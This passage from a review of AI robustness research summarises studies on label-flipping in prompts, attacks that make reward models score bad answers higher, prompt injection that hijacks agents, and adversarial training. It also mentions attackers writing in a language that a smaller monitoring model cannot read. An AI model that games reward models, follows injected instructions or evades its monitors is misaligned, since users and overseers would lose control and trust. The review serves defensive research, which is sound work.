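Stronger language models also seem to cope better when words are split into tokens in unusual ways. A model normally receives a word as one or a few familiar tokens, but software can feed it the same word letter by letter. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such splits, which had not appeared in their training. The best models kept 93.4% of their original performance with random splits and 90.8% with single letters, and stronger models were generally more robust. Because the words themselves don't change, the test measures tolerance of an unfamiliar format and is only weak evidence about how models handle malicious instructions.

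#### Learning from examples that are partly wrong

The title *Bigger Is Safer* makes a broader claim, which Zhang and colleagues support with a theorem and with experiments. The theorem concerns a simplified, single-layer version of the network behind language models. Given examples of a task, it has to infer the rule and apply it to a new case. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. The theorem gives an upper limit on the resulting error, and the limit implies that the shift the model can safely withstand is at least

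ρ_max ≥ C × √m

Here m is the size of the attention head, one of the network's internal components, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Doubling m raises the guaranteed tolerance by 41%. But this is a worst-case guarantee for a toy network, so it doesn't prove that a larger network performs better in practice. The argument also relies on a simplification that doesn't apply to real language models.

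In tests on real models, Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels on some of the examples in the prompt, marking safe requests as unsafe and unsafe ones as safe. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, that share rose from 0.44 for the smallest Qwen2.5-Instruct model to 0.51 and then 0.59 for the next two sizes. Larger models didn't always do better. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated a slightly larger share of flipped labels than the 7-billion-parameter one (0.60 compared with 0.57). In the Cerebras family, a 590-million-parameter model did better than one more than twice its size.

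The tolerances above 0.5 are strange because the researchers describe flipping at most half the labels. If more than half are wrong, the examples support the opposite of the intended rule, so a model that still answers correctly is probably ignoring them and relying on what it had already learned about safe and unsafe requests. That may be desirable behaviour, but it isn't robust learning from examples.

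The correlation of 0.90 between clean accuracy and tolerance, the highest in the table, is partly a result of how tolerance is defined. A model that scores below 70% with correct examples fails the 70% standard before anyone flips a label, so its tolerance is close to zero whatever its size. A fairer test would measure relative loss among the models that could do the task.

### Does scale help less against an attacker?

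In all three areas, the experimenters chose the changes without adjusting them to each model's responses. Results are less favourable when someone searches for a model's weaknesses.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. An attack succeeded if it found small edits that made a bad answer outscore a good one. They compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from one strong series, Skywork-Reward-V2, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack. In one test, the larger models were more likely to raise a good answer's score after an unrelated sentence was inserted into it. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they are a counterexample to the idea that a larger and more accurate reward model is always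 safer.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested models ranging about a thousandfold in size. They found that size alone didn't consistently improve resistance to attacks, but giving the attacker more computation reliably raised the attacks' success rate.

We would expect this difference because a persistent attacker needs only one success. Suppose a larger model halves the share of altered inputs that cause a failure, from 2% to 1%. It would make half as many mistakes on a fixed test, but an attacker with 200 independent attempts would still succeed at least once 87% of the time, compared with 98% against the smaller model.

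Greater capability may also make a system easier to attack. UK AISI points out that a company may use a smaller model to monitor a larger one. An attacker could then use a language or form of writing that the larger model can process but the monitor can't.

Still, the evidence for a divide between fixed changes and attackers comes from comparing different studies of different models, and there are exceptions on both sides. Xu and colleagues tested ten agents on fixed faults and still found only a weak link with general capability. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger image classifiers better resisted strong search-based attacks. In one of these studies, which trained classifiers on large sets of synthetic pictures, robustness rose with both model size and data, then levelled off near 90%. A cleaner experiment would test one series of models against both a fixed list of altered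 inputs and an attacker who searches among the same kinds of alteration.

Howe and colleagues trained language models to resist attacks and found that larger models needed fewer examples to learn the defence and often applied it better to new kinds of attack. This may reconcile some of these results, since scale may give little protection by itself but make defensive training more effective.

### What raises robustness at similar capability

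Adding a filter is the simplest way to change robustness without changing the model's abilities. The safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, reduced successful attacks this way, but a filter may help with only some kinds of harmful request. UK AISI notes that developers can design a monitoring model for one category of request, which leaves other categories much easier to attack.

Developers can also use *adversarial training*, in which they collect inputs that made a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. Howe and colleagues found that when a defender doubled the computation used for this training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own computation. The attacker therefore had the advantage at the model sizes they tested. They think this could reverse for much larger models, since the training became more effective with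 size, but that is an extrapolation.

#### Longer reasoning

A model can also spend more time reasoning before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation for each answer, without training them against the attacks. Attacks succeeded less often across a variety of tests, and in many the success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

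Reasoning had smaller effects in Gray Swan's competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that, in the first competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed saved attacks against Kimi K2, 35% succeeded with reasoning off and 30% with it on.

People selected these attacks because they worked against leading models, which may explain part of the difference. An attack can also succeed when the model understands what it is doing. If the model treats an instruction in an email as the user's own, more reasoning only helps it carry out the wrong task. Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary accuracy as well, so it can't cleanly test how robustness changes while capability stays the same.

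### Do the gains carry over to new attacks?

Defensive training often helps most against the attacks it includes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs covered by patterned masks. It became better at recognising photographs behind masks with new structures, but not behind masks in new colours. People identified more than 93% of the objects behind even the heaviest masks they saw.

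Tamber and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for reward models. They used four attacks: simple edits such as typos and repeated words, word swaps chosen using the model's internals, more natural-looking word swaps, and inserted sentences. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after different kinds of training.

| Training | Simple edits | Guided swaps | Natural swaps | Inserted sentences |
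|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Against guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of attack helped a little against every other kind, but much less than against the one it targeted. The exception was training against guided swaps, which also worked well against simple edits. Natural swaps succeeded nearly every time regardless of training, but success rates understate the benefit of training because the attacker had up to 512 rounds of edits. With the combined training, natural swaps needed an average of 83 rounds, up from 49.

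Training against one attack can make another easier. For rerankers, models that put search results in order, training against inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%. But it also raised the success rate of guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%, and those attacks needed fewer rounds. The combined training largely avoided this side effect and barely affected the models' ordinary accuracy.

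### When a bigger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of automatically generated attacks produces a stronger defence against indirect prompt injection. It used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they work. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

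The researchers then trained agents on each collection. In imitation training, the agent copies correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own actions and earns a reward for finishing the user's task while ignoring the injection. The researchers attacked the trained agents in three new ways. Two of the attacks revised their injections in response to the agent, making about 250 attempts per task. The table below shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

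| Agent and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. In a November news report, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) described the agents trained on the larger collection as "easier to hijack". The comparison is with agents trained on the smaller collection, not with agents that had no defensive training.

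The evidence that more attacks can be worse is weak, because three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. The fourth is eight tasks, but it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Zorz also notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary tasks. The results do show that doubling the share of practice tasks an attack tool can break doesn't guarantee a stronger defence.

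He and colleagues suspect that repetition is the cause. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns the same reward for reusing that trick as for finding another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on differences in wording, which a tool can create by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. They scored how well that list explained attacks from a separate source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a tool kept discovering new strategies, its score should have risen as its collection grew. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, it stopped rising or gradually fell after the early rounds. This supports the explanation, though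 the two tools also differ in other ways. A direct test would compare equally large collections of one tool's attacks, some with many strategies and some with few.

Imitation training gave the lowest hijacking rates, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to about 16%, a drop the table doesn't show. Some of that agent's apparent resistance may therefore just be inactivity.

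PIPETTE, the researchers' system, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that the existing list doesn't explain. It also changes the defensive training so that the agent checks whether each action serves the user's request and gets feedback on individual steps as well as the final result. After training, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Zorz reports that prewritten injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their injections still hijacked up to four of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model.
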